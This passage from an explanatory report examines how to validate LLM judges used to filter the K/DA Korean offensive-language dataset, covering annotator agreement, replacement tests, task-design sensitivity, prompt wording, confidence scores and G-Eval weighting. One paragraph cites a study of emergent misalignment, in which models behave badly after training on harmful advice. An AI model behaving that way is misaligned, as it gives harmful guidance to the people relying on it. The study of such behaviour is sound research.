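A forced choice between an accepted and a rejected sentence tests only how the filter ranks them. A filter that keeps 5% of candidates and one that keeps 95% could both match people's choices perfectly if the accepted sentence was better in every pair. But the stricter filter might discard most of the good candidates, and the looser one might keep most of the bad ones. Random pairs are also likely to include many easy contrasts, such as a faithful insult paired with an unrelated remark, and few of the borderline cases where a filter's cut-off matters.

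Jeon and colleagues could have measured the errors by showing people one candidate at a time and asking whether to keep it. Suppose people would reject 10 of 100 accepted candidates and keep 20 of 100 rejected ones. The meaning filter accepted about 48% of candidates, so out of every 1,000 it would keep 480, including 48 bad ones, and discard 520, including 104 good ones. These estimates would be rough, because with only 100 accepted candidates in the sample, the true share of bad ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

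### Why people's scores were higher than the model's

The same 15 people gave the finished dataset much higher scores for offensiveness than GPT-4 Turbo did.

| | People (50 pairs) | GPT-4 Turbo (500 pairs) | Cronbach's alpha among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall offensiveness | 4.196 | 2.719 | 0.924 |
| Implicit offensiveness | 4.196 | 2.622 | 0.889 |
| Consistency | 3.905 | 4.060 | 0.804 |

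The 1.6-point gap in implicit offensiveness is too large to be due to the small sample. Judging by the spread of GPT-4 Turbo's scores, an average over 50 pairs should usually fall within about 0.3 points of the full dataset's average.

However, GPT-4 Turbo and the human annotators had different scoring guides. GPT-4 Turbo had to give openly profane sentences a 1 for implicit offensiveness. The published score list for people has no such rule, and under it a sentence gets a 5 if it is offensive and perfectly meets at least one of the criteria. A sentence with an ordinary swear word and a sneer at some group could therefore get a 5 from a person and a 1 from the model, even if both followed their guides.

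This rule probably explains only a small part of the gap, since the gap is still 1.5 points for overall offensiveness, where GPT-4 Turbo's guide doesn't penalise profanity. The descriptions of the middle scores may matter more. People could give a 4 for "a certain degree of offensiveness", while GPT-4 Turbo's guide assigns a 2 or 3 to sentences with some potentially offensive elements. GPT-4 Turbo may also have missed insults that Korean speakers recognised. People weren't simply more generous, since they scored consistency slightly lower than the model did. People and the model would need to rate the same 50 pairs with the same guide to separate these explanations.

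Cronbach's alpha, in the last column, measures how stable the average rating of a group is. It rises with the number of raters, so a high value doesn't mean that individuals agree. If any two raters' scores have an average correlation of r, then for k raters it is approximately:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With 15 raters, an alpha of 0.889 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.35 between two raters. For consistency, the correlation is about 0.21. One annotator's opinion is therefore a poor standard for judging a filter, but the average of 15 is fairly dependable.

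Human and model ratings of "consistency" can differ widely without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. In an earlier evaluation, human raters gave K-OMG, a Korean dataset of comments and abusive replies, 4.17 for consistency, higher than K/DA's 3.905. But GPT-4 Turbo gave K-OMG 1.393. Jeon and colleagues point out that the human raters' instructions weren't identical to theirs and that those raters' alpha for consistency was only 0.26. The human raters may have judged whether the reply suited the comment.

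### The alternative annotator test

Even a well-designed comparison gives a developer only a score, such as a kappa of 0.5 or an accuracy of 80%, with no rule for deciding whether it is high enough. A person wouldn't reach 100% accuracy against a majority vote either, and the best achievable score varies by task. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the model with individual human annotators. If the model agrees with the other annotators about as well as a typical annotator does, a developer can use it in place of human annotators.

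The test needs at least three people to label the same items. Calderon and colleagues found that 50 to 100 items were often sufficient. For a filter, each label would be "accept" or "reject".

1. Set one person, j, aside. For each candidate i, calculate the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the model:

   S(model, i) = (number of remaining people who match the model) / (number of remaining people)

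   Then calculate S(person j, i) in the same way for the person set aside.

2. Count how often each does at least as well as the other. Ties count for both:

   ρ(model) = share of candidates where S(model, i) ≥ S(person j, i)

   ρ(person) = share of candidates where S(person j, i) ≥ S(model, i)

3. Choose a margin, ε, which is how much worse the model may be in exchange for its lower cost. Then test whether ρ(model) is significantly higher than ρ(person) − ε. For each candidate, let d be 1 if only the person did at least as well as the other, −1 if only the model did, and 0 if they tied. With n candidates, an average difference of d̄ and a standard deviation of s, the test statistic is:

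   t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

   The model beats person j if t is far enough below zero.

4. Repeat this for every person, and correct the results for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Imagine that three people, Ana, Ben and Chris, label 100 candidates. The tester sets Ana aside. Ana and the model tie on 84 candidates, mostly because they give the same label. On nine of the others the model sides with Ben and Chris against Ana, and on seven Ana sides with them against the model. So ρ(model) is 0.93 and ρ(person) is 0.91, which makes d̄ −0.02. The standard deviation is about 0.40. With a margin of 0.1:

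t = (−0.02 − 0.10) / (0.40 / √100) = −3.0

This p-value is low enough for the model to pass the test against Ana, even after the correction for three tests, which lowers the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to between 0.009 and 0.027. Without the margin, t would be only −0.5, and the model would fail. The data establish only that the model is unlikely to be worse than Ana by more than the tester is willing to accept, not that it is better.

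The verdict depends heavily on the margin. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The model gets more leeway against experts because they cost more to hire. In their experiments, the models failed on nearly every dataset when the margin was under 0.05 and passed on nearly every one when it was over 0.3. A developer who chose the margin after seeing the results could therefore get almost any verdict.

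With the suggested margins, at least one of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, passed on nine of ten datasets with some form of prompt. But a model could pass on one aspect of a task and fail on another. When judging replies to questions from queer teenagers, all six models passed on whether a reply was sensitive, but all failed on four of the other nine questions about the replies. Those four tended to need more emotional intelligence or understanding of context. K/DA's filters need separate tests for meaning and tone, because passing one would be little evidence of passing the other.

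### When nearly every label is the same

A model can pass the alternative annotator test by giving every item the same label if people nearly always choose that label. On one dataset of summaries, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. A model that always gave the top score would tie with the person set aside on most items and pass. Mistral, a small open model, passed on this aspect because it gave the top score about as often as people did. A strict filter that rejected every candidate could pass the same way if people would also reject nearly all of them.

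Calderon and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to items with a rare label. Each item's weight is the total number of items divided by the number that share its majority label, where the majority excludes the person set aside. If people reject 90 of 100 candidates and accept 10, each rejected candidate gets a weight of about 1.1 and each accepted one a weight of 10. The two groups then count equally, and a filter that rejects everything loses its advantage.

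But the verdict then depends heavily on the 10 accepted candidates. The effective number of items, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is only 36 for this batch. A developer would do better to have people label similar numbers of accepted and rejected candidates, as long as any estimate of the overall error rate accounts for the retention rate.

### Testing without a fixed group of annotators

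Crowdsourced datasets rarely have three people who all label the same 100 items. For ParaDetox, for example, many workers each did part of the job. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs at least three labels per item but no record of who gave them.

The AltRA-Test asks what happens to human agreement when a model takes one person's place. It draws a random sample of the items, allowing repeats, and picks three human labels for each. It measures the agreement among these labels, usually with Krippendorff's alpha, and calls the result R(human). Then it replaces one label per item with the model's and measures agreement again, which gives R(mixed). The test also has a margin, which grows with human disagreement:

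adjusted gap = R(mixed) − R(human) + 0.1 × (1 − R(human))

The procedure repeats this a few hundred times with new samples. The model passes if the adjusted gap is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions. For example, when human agreement is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so a model that lowers agreement to 0.58 may pass and one that lowers it to 0.50 should fail. For panels of more than three people, the margin shrinks in proportion, because replacing one person has less effect on a larger group.

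Omar and colleagues checked the test with simulated annotators whose true error rates they knew. With 200 items and four possible labels, it passed 98% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated annotators and about 1% of those that were less accurate. It also passed more of the better models than the older test did when both wrongly passed worse models at the same rate. But with only two possible labels, it passed 82% of the better models. An accept-or-reject filter has two labels, so a developer testing one should collect more than the 100 items that are often enough for other tasks.

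Some evidence also comes from real labels. Omar and colleagues compared 45 combinations of models and prompts with human annotators on a collection of photographs with known contents. Nine combinations were at least as accurate as the annotators, and eight of those passed. None of the other 36 did. Unlike the contents of these photographs, however, the offensiveness of a sentence depends on people's judgments.

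### Why low human agreement makes passing easy

The AltRA-Test's margin is too large when people hardly agree. At a human agreement of 0.17, which was K/DA's kappa for meaning, the margin is 0.083, so a model could reduce agreement by nearly half and still be within it. At an agreement of 0.05, the margin is 0.095, which exceeds the agreement.

We can calculate where even random labels would fall within the margin. Three labels form three couples, and replacing one label with a random one leaves only one couple with any real agreement. If the random labels have the same overall mix as the human ones, agreement falls to a third of its former value, a loss of two-thirds of R(human). This loss is smaller than the margin when

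2/3 × R(human) < 0.1 × (1 − R(human))

which is true for any R(human) below about 0.13. The test also requires statistical confidence, so random labels fail somewhat below that point too. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a random model never passed when human agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed 6% to 12% of the time between 0.05 and 0.1, and 62% to 92% of the time below 0.05.

They therefore recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. K/DA's figure for meaning is below this limit, and its figure for tone is barely above it. If one answer was much more common than the other and this lowered the kappas, the labelers may have shared a clearer standard than the figures suggest. But Jeon and colleagues would still need to collect new labels, ideally for single candidates and with a better balance between the two answers, before they could use either replacement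 test to evaluate their filters meaningfully.

### How recent models did on offensive language

Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 cases with the standard prompt, which asked them to reason before answering, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets.

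The results for offensive language were mixed. On a dataset about the severity of hate speech, none of the 11 text models passed with the standard prompt. The best ones lowered agreement only from 0.53 to about 0.50. That drop is smaller than the margin of 0.047, so they presumably failed because 300 items left the result too uncertain, and they might have passed with more. On a dataset of abusive messages to chatbots, where human agreement was 0.72, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna passed with their best prompts.

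Irony is closer to the mockery that K/DA's tone filter has to recognise. On an irony detection dataset, the AltRA-Test passed nine of 11 models, while the older test, with a margin of 0.1, passed none. Human agreement was only 0.20, the recommended minimum. Omar and colleagues can't tell which test was correct, because irony has no independent answer key.

The AltRA-Test and the older test gave the same verdict in 68 of 94 cases across nine datasets where both could be run. The AltRA-Test passed 44 models and the older test 42, so about half of the verdicts would have matched by chance, and Cohen's kappa between the two tests is about 0.44. So whether a model is a valid replacement depends considerably on which reasonable definition of replacement a developer chooses. A developer should at least choose the test and the margin before collecting the labels, and report human agreement next to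 the verdict.

### Is disagreement over offence noise?

Both tests reward a model for agreeing with the group. Critics object that disagreement over offensive language is often informative, and that treating it as noise will favour models that ignore minorities. Calderon and colleagues accept much of this. They point out that often only one sensitive annotator, frequently from an underrepresented group, recognises that a sentence is offensive, and a majority vote discards that person's judgment.

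A proof in the paper that proposes the test supports the objection. It shows that when the labels are categories, the best possible model under the test is one that always gives the majority's label. Such a model does at least as well as whichever person the tester sets aside. A model can therefore get a perfect result without ever recognising an insult that only a minority of people notice.

Omar and colleagues show the same effect in simulations with two groups of annotators who hold different views. A model that followed the larger group often passed, even when it was somewhat less accurate than the annotators. When the larger group dominated, a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even when it represented that group's views more accurately than the group's own members did.

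They reply that the purpose of the labels matters. Researchers who study differences of opinion should preserve them, but a dataset for training or evaluating a model usually needs one answer per item. Labels for such a dataset are useful to the extent that they capture the annotators' shared judgment. This is a reasonable defence of the tests for K/DA's purpose, since a filter must either accept or reject each candidate. But the need for one answer doesn't determine whose judgment the filter should follow. A developer could just as well keep every candidate that at least one group of people finds offensive.

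Omar and colleagues also offer a way to check for this. If the labels come with information about the annotators, a developer can run the test separately within each group. They tried this on DICES-350, a dataset of chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. The annotators fell into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when all the annotators were pooled, but only Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open model, passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both narrowly failed among the Latinx annotators, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others. With 13 tests per model, an occasional narrow failure could be chance, but all three models failed in the same group.

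Developers who don't know who gave which label can use a stricter version of the test, which also fails a model for making the labels more uniform than people's. This version needs far more data. With 300 items, it passed simulated models only 52% of the time, even though they were exactly as accurate as the people.

### Disagreement about what a sentence means

The debate about sensitivity covers only part of K/DA's problem. Two people who understand a sentence the same way can differ over whether it is offensive, but people can also disagree because only one of them knows what a word means. If 14 people read an unfamiliar slang name as harmless and the fifteenth recognises it from a forum, they disagree because the fifteenth knows something the others don't, not just because that person is more easily offended. Missing knowledge may also explain why the crowd workers in Huang and colleagues'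 study changed their ratings once they read what the tweets implied.

A majority vote is a poor standard in such cases, and any other measure of agreement is no better if neither the model nor the annotators can recognize the insult. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that a model shares with people. This is the most serious limit on using human agreement to validate K/DA's tone filter, because the pipeline is designed to collect obscure slang, and Jeon and colleagues don't mention requiring their judges to be regular readers of the forums.

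Better-informed annotators would help, but more annotators of the same kind wouldn't. Calderon and colleagues describe a variant of their test for cases where only one expert is available. The expert's labels become the standard, and the test compares how closely the model and several ordinary annotators match them. For K/DA, the expert could be someone who reads the three forums every day. If GPT-4 Turbo matched that person's labels more closely than other Korean speakers did, it could reasonably replace those speakers, even where most of them disagreed with it. A single expert has blind spots and personal views, so two or three forum readers would be safer, particularly for jokes about groups that none of them belongs to.

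## How much do the labels depend on the task design and the model?

The replacement tests above check one model with one prompt. Even if a filter passes, its labels might have been different if the developer had changed a seemingly minor detail, such as sending candidates in batches instead of one by one. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices matter when models label offensive language and hate speech.

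### Twelve ways to ask about the same tweets

They gave seven models the same 3,000 English tweets and asked whether each contained offensive language and whether it contained hate speech. The definitions never changed, but three other things did:

- The model answered both questions in one reply, with either question first, or answered them in separate calls.
- It received the tweets one at a time or in batches of six.
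- It gave only labels, or labels with a confidence score from 0% to 100%.

Together these options make 12 task designs. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each design, which produced almost 756,000 labels per question.

This set-up separates reliability from sensitivity. Reliability is whether a model repeats its labels when nothing changes, and sensitivity is how much the labels change under another reasonable design. The terms come from *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a 2026 report by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR).

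| Comparison | Median kappa |
|---|---|
| Same model and design, repeated runs | 0.91 |
| Same model, different designs | 0.76 |
| Model against the human majority | 0.54 |

Random variation between runs does not fully explain the drop from 0.91 to 0.76. Before comparing designs, Reiter and colleagues took the label that each model gave in most of its three runs, which removes much of the randomness. The averages still fell in the same order for all seven models, from GPT-5.4 (0.93, 0.84 and 0.59) down to the small Llama 3.1 8B (0.46, 0.35 and 0.34). A developer who only reran the same prompt would have concluded that most of these models were very dependable.

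### The same change can push models in opposite directions

On average, batching lowered the share of tweets labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points. Asking for confidence raised it by 2.3 points, and asking both questions together, with offensive language first, raised it by 2.7. The effects differed widely between models, especially for hate speech. The first column of figures below gives each model's estimated hate-speech rate with separate questions, single tweets and no confidence score. The other columns give the change in percentage points from each choice.

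| Model | Starting rate | Both questions, offensive language first | Both questions, hate speech first | Confidence requested | Batches of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 43.4% | −5.5 | −3.3 | +2.0 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | +1.4 | +0.4 | −1.5 | +3.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 24.2% | +11.7 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +8.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 34.0% | −2.6 | +2.3 | −0.2 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.2% | −1.4 | −8.8 | −12.3 | +11.0 |
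| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.5% | +4.9 | +0.1 | +1.0 | −4.2 |
| Llama 4 | 34.9% | +7.5 | +3.8 | +2.7 | −0.8 |

Batching raised the hate-speech rate for three models and lowered it for four. Swapping the order of the two questions changed the rate by 11 points with Mistral Large 3 but by one point with GPT-5.4. A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction for batching, or assume that a design tested on one model will work the same way on another.

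### What this would do to a filter

Across all 84 combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. If a developer had 10,000 similar items and kept those the model labelled hateful, the dataset could contain anywhere from 1,450 to 5,300 items. K/DA's tone prompts differed even more in how much they kept, but they also defined the target differently, whereas these 84 combinations used identical definitions.

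Choosing one model narrows the range, but the number of items kept still varies with the task design. Based on the summed effects in the table, Mistral Large 3 would keep between about 2,400 and 4,600 of the 10,000 items, and GPT-5.4 between about 1,550 and 2,200.

Retention rates also understate how many labels change, because items that enter the dataset can replace others that leave it. The share of tweets that GPT-5.4 labeled as hate speech was fairly steady, yet 14.6% of the tweets changed label under at least one design. With Mistral Large 3, 37.9% did.

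Batching is the choice most relevant to K/DA, whose meaning filter judges five candidates in one prompt. Batching cut the cost of labelling by about 76%, but Reiter and colleagues' batches contained unrelated tweets, whereas K/DA's contain five versions of one sentence. A model might judge those versions more consistently because it can compare them, or it might reject an acceptable candidate because a better one is in the same batch. The tweet experiment can't show which is more likely, and it didn't test meaning preservation.

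Reiter and colleagues also didn't train any models on the labels. Their results show that task design can change a dataset considerably, but they don't show how much worse a detoxification model trained on it would be.

### Where the design effects of 76.7 and 110.6 come from

Researchers who estimate how common hate speech is usually report a margin of error, but the standard calculation covers only the variation from which tweets were sampled. For 3,000 tweets, this margin is about 1.5 percentage points for offensive language and 1.7 for hate speech. Reiter and colleagues estimated how much the other sources of variation add. The figures below are standard deviations in percentage points.

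| Source of variation | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Which tweets are in the sample | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Repeated runs | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Task design | 5.60 | 5.72 |
| Choice of model | 3.25 | 6.93 |

Independent sources of variation add up as variances, which are squared standard deviations. The design effect is the total variance divided by the sampling variance. For offensive language:

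(0.75² + 0.36² + 5.60² + 3.25²) / 0.75² ≈ 76

The published figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 76.7 for offensive language and 110.6 for hate speech. Dividing the 3,000 tweets by these figures shows that the estimates are as uncertain as if a perfectly stable labeller had read only 39 tweets for offensive language and 27 for hate speech. The margins of error grow to 12.8 and 17.7 points, respectively.

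The design effects look more dramatic than the margins partly because the sample was large. With 300 tweets, the labels would depend on the design just as much, but the sampling variance would be ten times as high and the design effect for offensive language would be only about 8. The margins are a better guide to this dependence, but they assume that a researcher picks at random from these seven models and 12 designs. Most developers would try a few models first and avoid Llama 3.1 8B.

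Labelling more tweets with the same set-up wouldn't help much. It would reduce the sampling error, which is already small, but not the variation caused by the task design and the model.

### Are people less sensitive to the design?

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had earlier collected labels for the same tweets from 917 crowd workers, using five versions of the task. One version asked about hate speech and offensive language on a single screen. Two versions put the questions on separate screens, one version for each order. In the last two, workers answered one question for all their tweets before starting on the other, again with one version for each order. Across the five versions, the share of labels marking hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%, and the share marking offensive language from 51.6% to 59.0%.

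The human design effects were between 13 and 15, far below the models' 76.7 and 110.6. But the models' figures include the choice of model, which has no equivalent in the human experiment. Without it, they fall to 57.7 and 45.5. The crowd workers weren't asked for confidence scores, so Reiter and colleagues also compared them with only the six model designs that didn't request any. The standard deviation across those designs was 4.6 points for offensive language and 5.1 for hate speech, compared with 3.3 and 2.7 for people.

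Even this comparison is inexact, because no human version grouped tweets in sixes. Batching lowered Llama 3.1 8B's rate of offensive-language labels by 20 points, much more than any other model's. A rough calculation from the published effects suggests that without this model, the spread would be slightly smaller than the human spread for offensive language but still larger for hate speech.

People's labels for individual tweets varied more between task designs than their totals did. When Kern and colleagues compared the majority labels from different versions, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.63 and 0.74 for offensive language and between 0.48 and 0.60 for hate speech. The models' median kappa across designs was higher, at 0.76. Many of the human labels apparently differed in both directions, so the totals hardly moved, while a new design tended to make a model stricter or more lenient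 overall. Some of the human disagreement arose because different people worked on each version. The models' kappa of 0.54 against the human majority looks less poor given that two small groups of people agreed only about that well on hate speech.

However, the models called roughly 79% of the tweets offensive, whereas about 56% of the human labels were "offensive". A filter with the same tendency would accept many sentences that most people consider harmless, even if its labels were consistent.

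How people respond to a task design also doesn't predict how a model will. Asking both questions together lowered the rate of offensive-language labels by 6.0 points among people but raised it by 2.7 points among models. Testing the instructions on crowd workers can reveal a confusing definition, but the developer still has to test them on the model.

### Rewording the same question

Reiter and colleagues kept the wording almost constant, so their figures leave out the variation that wording causes. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts that made the same request in different words. The task was to sort 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a number, a person or a place. GPT-4o mini was right 80.8% of the time when told to identify the expected type of answer, but only 54.6% of the time with a more conversational prompt about what someone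 asking the question would expect. On average, two prompts produced the same label for about 71% of the questions.

Liu also had the models rate the truth of 1,200 political statements on a six-level scale, and concludes that wording matters less when a task depends on factual knowledge. The evidence for this is weak. Agreement varied less from one pair of prompts to another, but it wasn't high. Pairs of prompts gave identical ratings to 46% to 71% of the statements. These percentages don't correct for chance agreement, and neither task involved offensiveness.

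Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges, including newer models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. To separate the effect of wording from random variation, they compared how often a judge gave the same answer to two wordings of a prompt with how often it did so when an identical prompt was repeated. Rewording lowered agreement by 18 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, but by only 6 points when they judged whether a statement was correct, yes or no. Gemini 3.7 Flash's agreement fell by less than 2 points on the yes-or-no task. An accept-or-reject filter built on a good current model may therefore be much less sensitive to wording than Liu's results suggest, although offensiveness is more open to interpretation than factual accuracy.

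The test closest to judging meaning preservation gave a worse result. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026), five models rated how much content two texts shared, using five prompts with the same meaning. Fleiss' kappa across the prompts averaged 0.39. People who followed reworded instructions reached 0.80, though that figure averages over several tasks. The ratings ran from 1 to 5, and this kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement, so a yes-or-no version might have shown more agreement.

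Combining several prompts helps. When Liu took the majority label from ten prompts, agreement between these majority labels rose to about 95%, though the groups of ten may have overlapped because they were drawn from only 20 prompts. Subasic and colleagues got their best results by using a rating only if more than half of the prompts produced it. On the shared-content task, this raised the correlation with human scores from 0.44 for the best single prompt to 0.63. Part of the gain probably comes from dropping difficult items, which a filter can also do. Five prompts with two possible verdicts always produce a majority, so a developer would need a stricter rule to drop doubtful candidates, such as requiring four votes out of five. Liu points out that voting can't correct a mistake the model makes under every wording.

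Clearer prompts may also reduce the problem. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the sensitivity to prompts that barely describe the task. On a multiple-choice test, the standard deviation of Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 14.4 points across ten bare prompts and 0.6 points across ten that stated the task and the possible answers. Adding worked examples often helped too, but full instructions didn't make results steadier on every task.

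The labels changed even though Reiter and colleagues' prompts included definitions and a sample answer. They didn't test different sets of worked examples or let the models reason before answering, so it's unclear whether either change would make a filter's labels more consistent or add another source of variation.

No style of prompt seems to be a safe default. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) examined how often labels from 18 models led to wrong statistical conclusions in social science. Prompt design choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in that risk, yet switching between a few paraphrases and models could produce almost any conclusion. Both findings can be true if a choice that helps in one case hurts in another, as batching did with the tweets.

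### Does stated confidence identify the unstable labels?

Zhang and colleagues found that stated confidence was a poor guide to which labels were wrong, but it might still predict which ones would change under another task design. Reiter and colleagues tested this by grouping labels with similar confidence scores and comparing each group's average score with how often its labels matched another set. If labels with 90% confidence match 97% of the time, the gap is 7 points. The table gives the average gaps.

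| Labels used for comparison | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and design, another run | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| Same model, another design | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Human majority | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| One human annotator | 21.8 | 16.3 |

Reiter and colleagues write that a model's confidence corresponds most closely to how consistently it repeats its outputs, but by their figures it corresponds more closely to agreement across task designs. This may be a coincidence. Most models' average confidence was between 80% and 95%. They repeated their labels more often than that when nothing changed, and switching designs lowered agreement to roughly their stated confidence. A model that gave every label 90% confidence could also have a small gap between confidence and agreement, but its scores would be useless for choosing which labels to check.

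A more informative test is whether the labels that changed had lower confidence scores than those that didn't. For GPT-5.4, a randomly chosen tweet whose label changed between designs received a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen stable one about 93% of the time, which is high enough to be useful (guessing would give 50%). But the figure was only 71% for GPT-4o mini on offensive language and 68% for Llama 3.1 8B on hate speech. Developers therefore have to run their model under several designs to find out whether its scores can be trusted, although the scores were supposed to make those extra runs unnecessary.

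The confidence scores also depend on the task design. Batching lowered average confidence in the offensive-language labels by 6.6 points, so a cut-off chosen for single items would send more batched items to a person. Asking for a score can also change the label, as it did for Llama 3.1 8B on hate speech.

Disagreement between prompts may be a better warning sign. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave seven open models 64 versions of each prompt by including or omitting six parts, such as the definition or the classification rules. Three people had also labelled the texts, which came from 14 political science studies. In the studies where people agreed relatively well, GPT-OSS-20B gave different labels under two randomly chosen prompts about 4% of the time for texts that all three people had labelled alike, and about 17% of the time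 for texts they had labelled differently. Six of the seven models showed this pattern, but it was clear in only three when a single prompt was repeated ten times.

### A minimal test

Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two reasonable designs on the same items with the same model. The designs should differ in something that could affect borderline cases, such as batching or the order of questions.

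A developer could test a filter by having it judge 200 candidates twice, once singly and once in batches of five. Suppose it accepts 90 candidates singly and 110 in batches, with 80 accepted both times. The totals differ by only 20, but the verdicts differ on 40 candidates, because 10 passed only singly and 30 passed only in batches. Running each design a second time shows how many of those 40 differences might be random. If repeated runs of the same design differ on only five or six candidates, most of the 40 verdicts changed because of the design.

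Someone who knows the slang should then read the 40 candidates and decide which design judged them better. They should also read a few candidates on which both designs agreed.

The developer should repeat the comparison for every model under consideration, because the effects can reverse from one model to another. This is inexpensive, since labelling 3,000 tweets once with GPT-5.4 cost about $4 one at a time and $1 in batches. Even if two designs give similar results, a third might not, so a developer who plans to publish a retention rate should test more designs and report the range.

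## How does G-Eval produce a score, and how can the score mislead?

Task design affects scores as well as verdicts. Jeon and colleagues chose K/DA's filter prompts partly by comparing average scores from G-Eval, the scoring method that Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced in *G-EVAL*. If those scores were misleading, they could have led Jeon and colleagues to choose the wrong filter.

### From a criterion to a number

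Liu and colleagues designed G-Eval for texts that have no single correct version, such as summaries of news articles. It has four steps:

1. The researcher writes a short description of the task and a criterion. For coherence, the criterion says that a summary should be well structured and build from sentence to sentence.
2. The researcher adds the words "Evaluation Steps:" and the model writes the steps itself. For coherence, it wrote that the judge should identify the article's key points, check whether the summary presents them in a clear and logical order, and then give a score from 1 to 5.
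3. The researcher adds the article, the summary and a form with a blank next to the word "Coherence". The model fills in the blank with a number.
4. Software takes the probability that the model assigned to each possible number and calculates the weighted average.

Liu and colleagues call the generated steps a chain of thought, a term that usually means reasoning about a particular case. Here the steps are general instructions that apply to every summary, and the form has room only for scores, so the model doesn't discuss a summary before scoring it. The steps can contradict the form. For a criterion about whether chatbot replies are engaging, the model wrote a step that requires a brief explanation, which the form has no room for.

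If s₁ to sₙ are the possible scores and p(sᵢ) is the probability of each, the result is:

score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

Suppose a judge scores how well two rewrites of "are you good at Rummikub?" keep its meaning, and assigns these probabilities:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rewrite | 0% | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0% | 3 | 3.20 |
| Second rewrite | 5% | 35% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 3 | 2.55 |

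The two rewrites tie on the judge's most likely number, but the weighted score also reflects the second most likely number, which was a 4 for the first rewrite and a 2 for the second. Liu and colleagues added the weighting because one number, such as 3, often dominates a judge's scores, and models tend to give whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals.

The average also hides the judge's uncertainty. Suppose a candidate sentence contains a slang word that could be harmless or a coded insult. The judge might assign a probability of 50% to an implicit offensiveness of 1 and 50% to a 5. The weighted score is 3, the same as for a sentence that the judge rates as mildly offensive with a probability near 100%. The full set of probabilities would show that somebody who knows the slang should check the first sentence.

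Weighted scores can mislead more seriously when a study applies a cut-off. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, a study of models that behave badly after training on harmful advice, Saxena (2026) used weighted scores from GPT-4o on a scale from 0 to 100. A coherent response counted as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30. If a judge gave a 60% probability to a score of 20 and 40% to a score of 50, the weighted score would be 32 and the response wouldn't count as misaligned, even though 20 was the more probable score.

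Some models don't provide their probabilities. GPT-4 didn't at the time, so Liu and colleagues asked it for each score 20 times and used the share of each answer to estimate its probability. For the first rewrite in the table, an average of 20 answers would typically miss the true weighted score by about 0.13. That error is small compared with the gap between the two rewrites, but it could change the order of rewrites with closer scores.

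### How K/DA's guides define the scores

Jeon and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo a criterion, a list of steps and a scoring guide for each quality they measured. They don't say whether they weighted the scores by probability. Each guide has five numbers but describes only three levels, because 4 and 5 share a description and so do 2 and 3. The human raters had a separate description for every number, but GPT-4 Turbo had no stated basis for choosing between a 4 and a 5.

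The guide for implicit offensiveness uses the same three checks as the tone filter, but to score high, a sentence must also be offensive without common profanity. The score therefore combines how insulting a sentence is with how well it hides the insult, so harmless and openly profane sentences both score 1. The guide lists words such as "stupid" and "trash" as common profanity, whereas the tone filter's prompt refers only to explicit curse words. A sentence that calls someone stupid could pass the filter and still score 1.

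The consistency guide can leave a candidate with no fitting score. Its first check is that the candidate doesn't answer the source. A score of 4 or 5 requires that the candidate completely preserve the context, while every lower score requires that it "does not satisfy the first definition". If that phrase refers to the first check, only candidates that answer the source can score below 4. The rewritten wish for a sister neither answers the source nor preserves the context, so no score fits it. The QA filter prompt had a similar gap for faithful rewrites.

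GPT-4 Turbo probably gave such candidates low scores anyway, since the general purpose of the guide is clear. But the rules give it no reason to choose a 1 over a 3, and irrelevant candidates are among the errors the score is supposed to detect. Two separate questions would avoid the problem: whether the candidate replies to the source, and whether it makes the same statement or asks the same question. The answers would also show which kind of error a filter had missed, which an average of 4.060 doesn't show.

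### The original test and later judges

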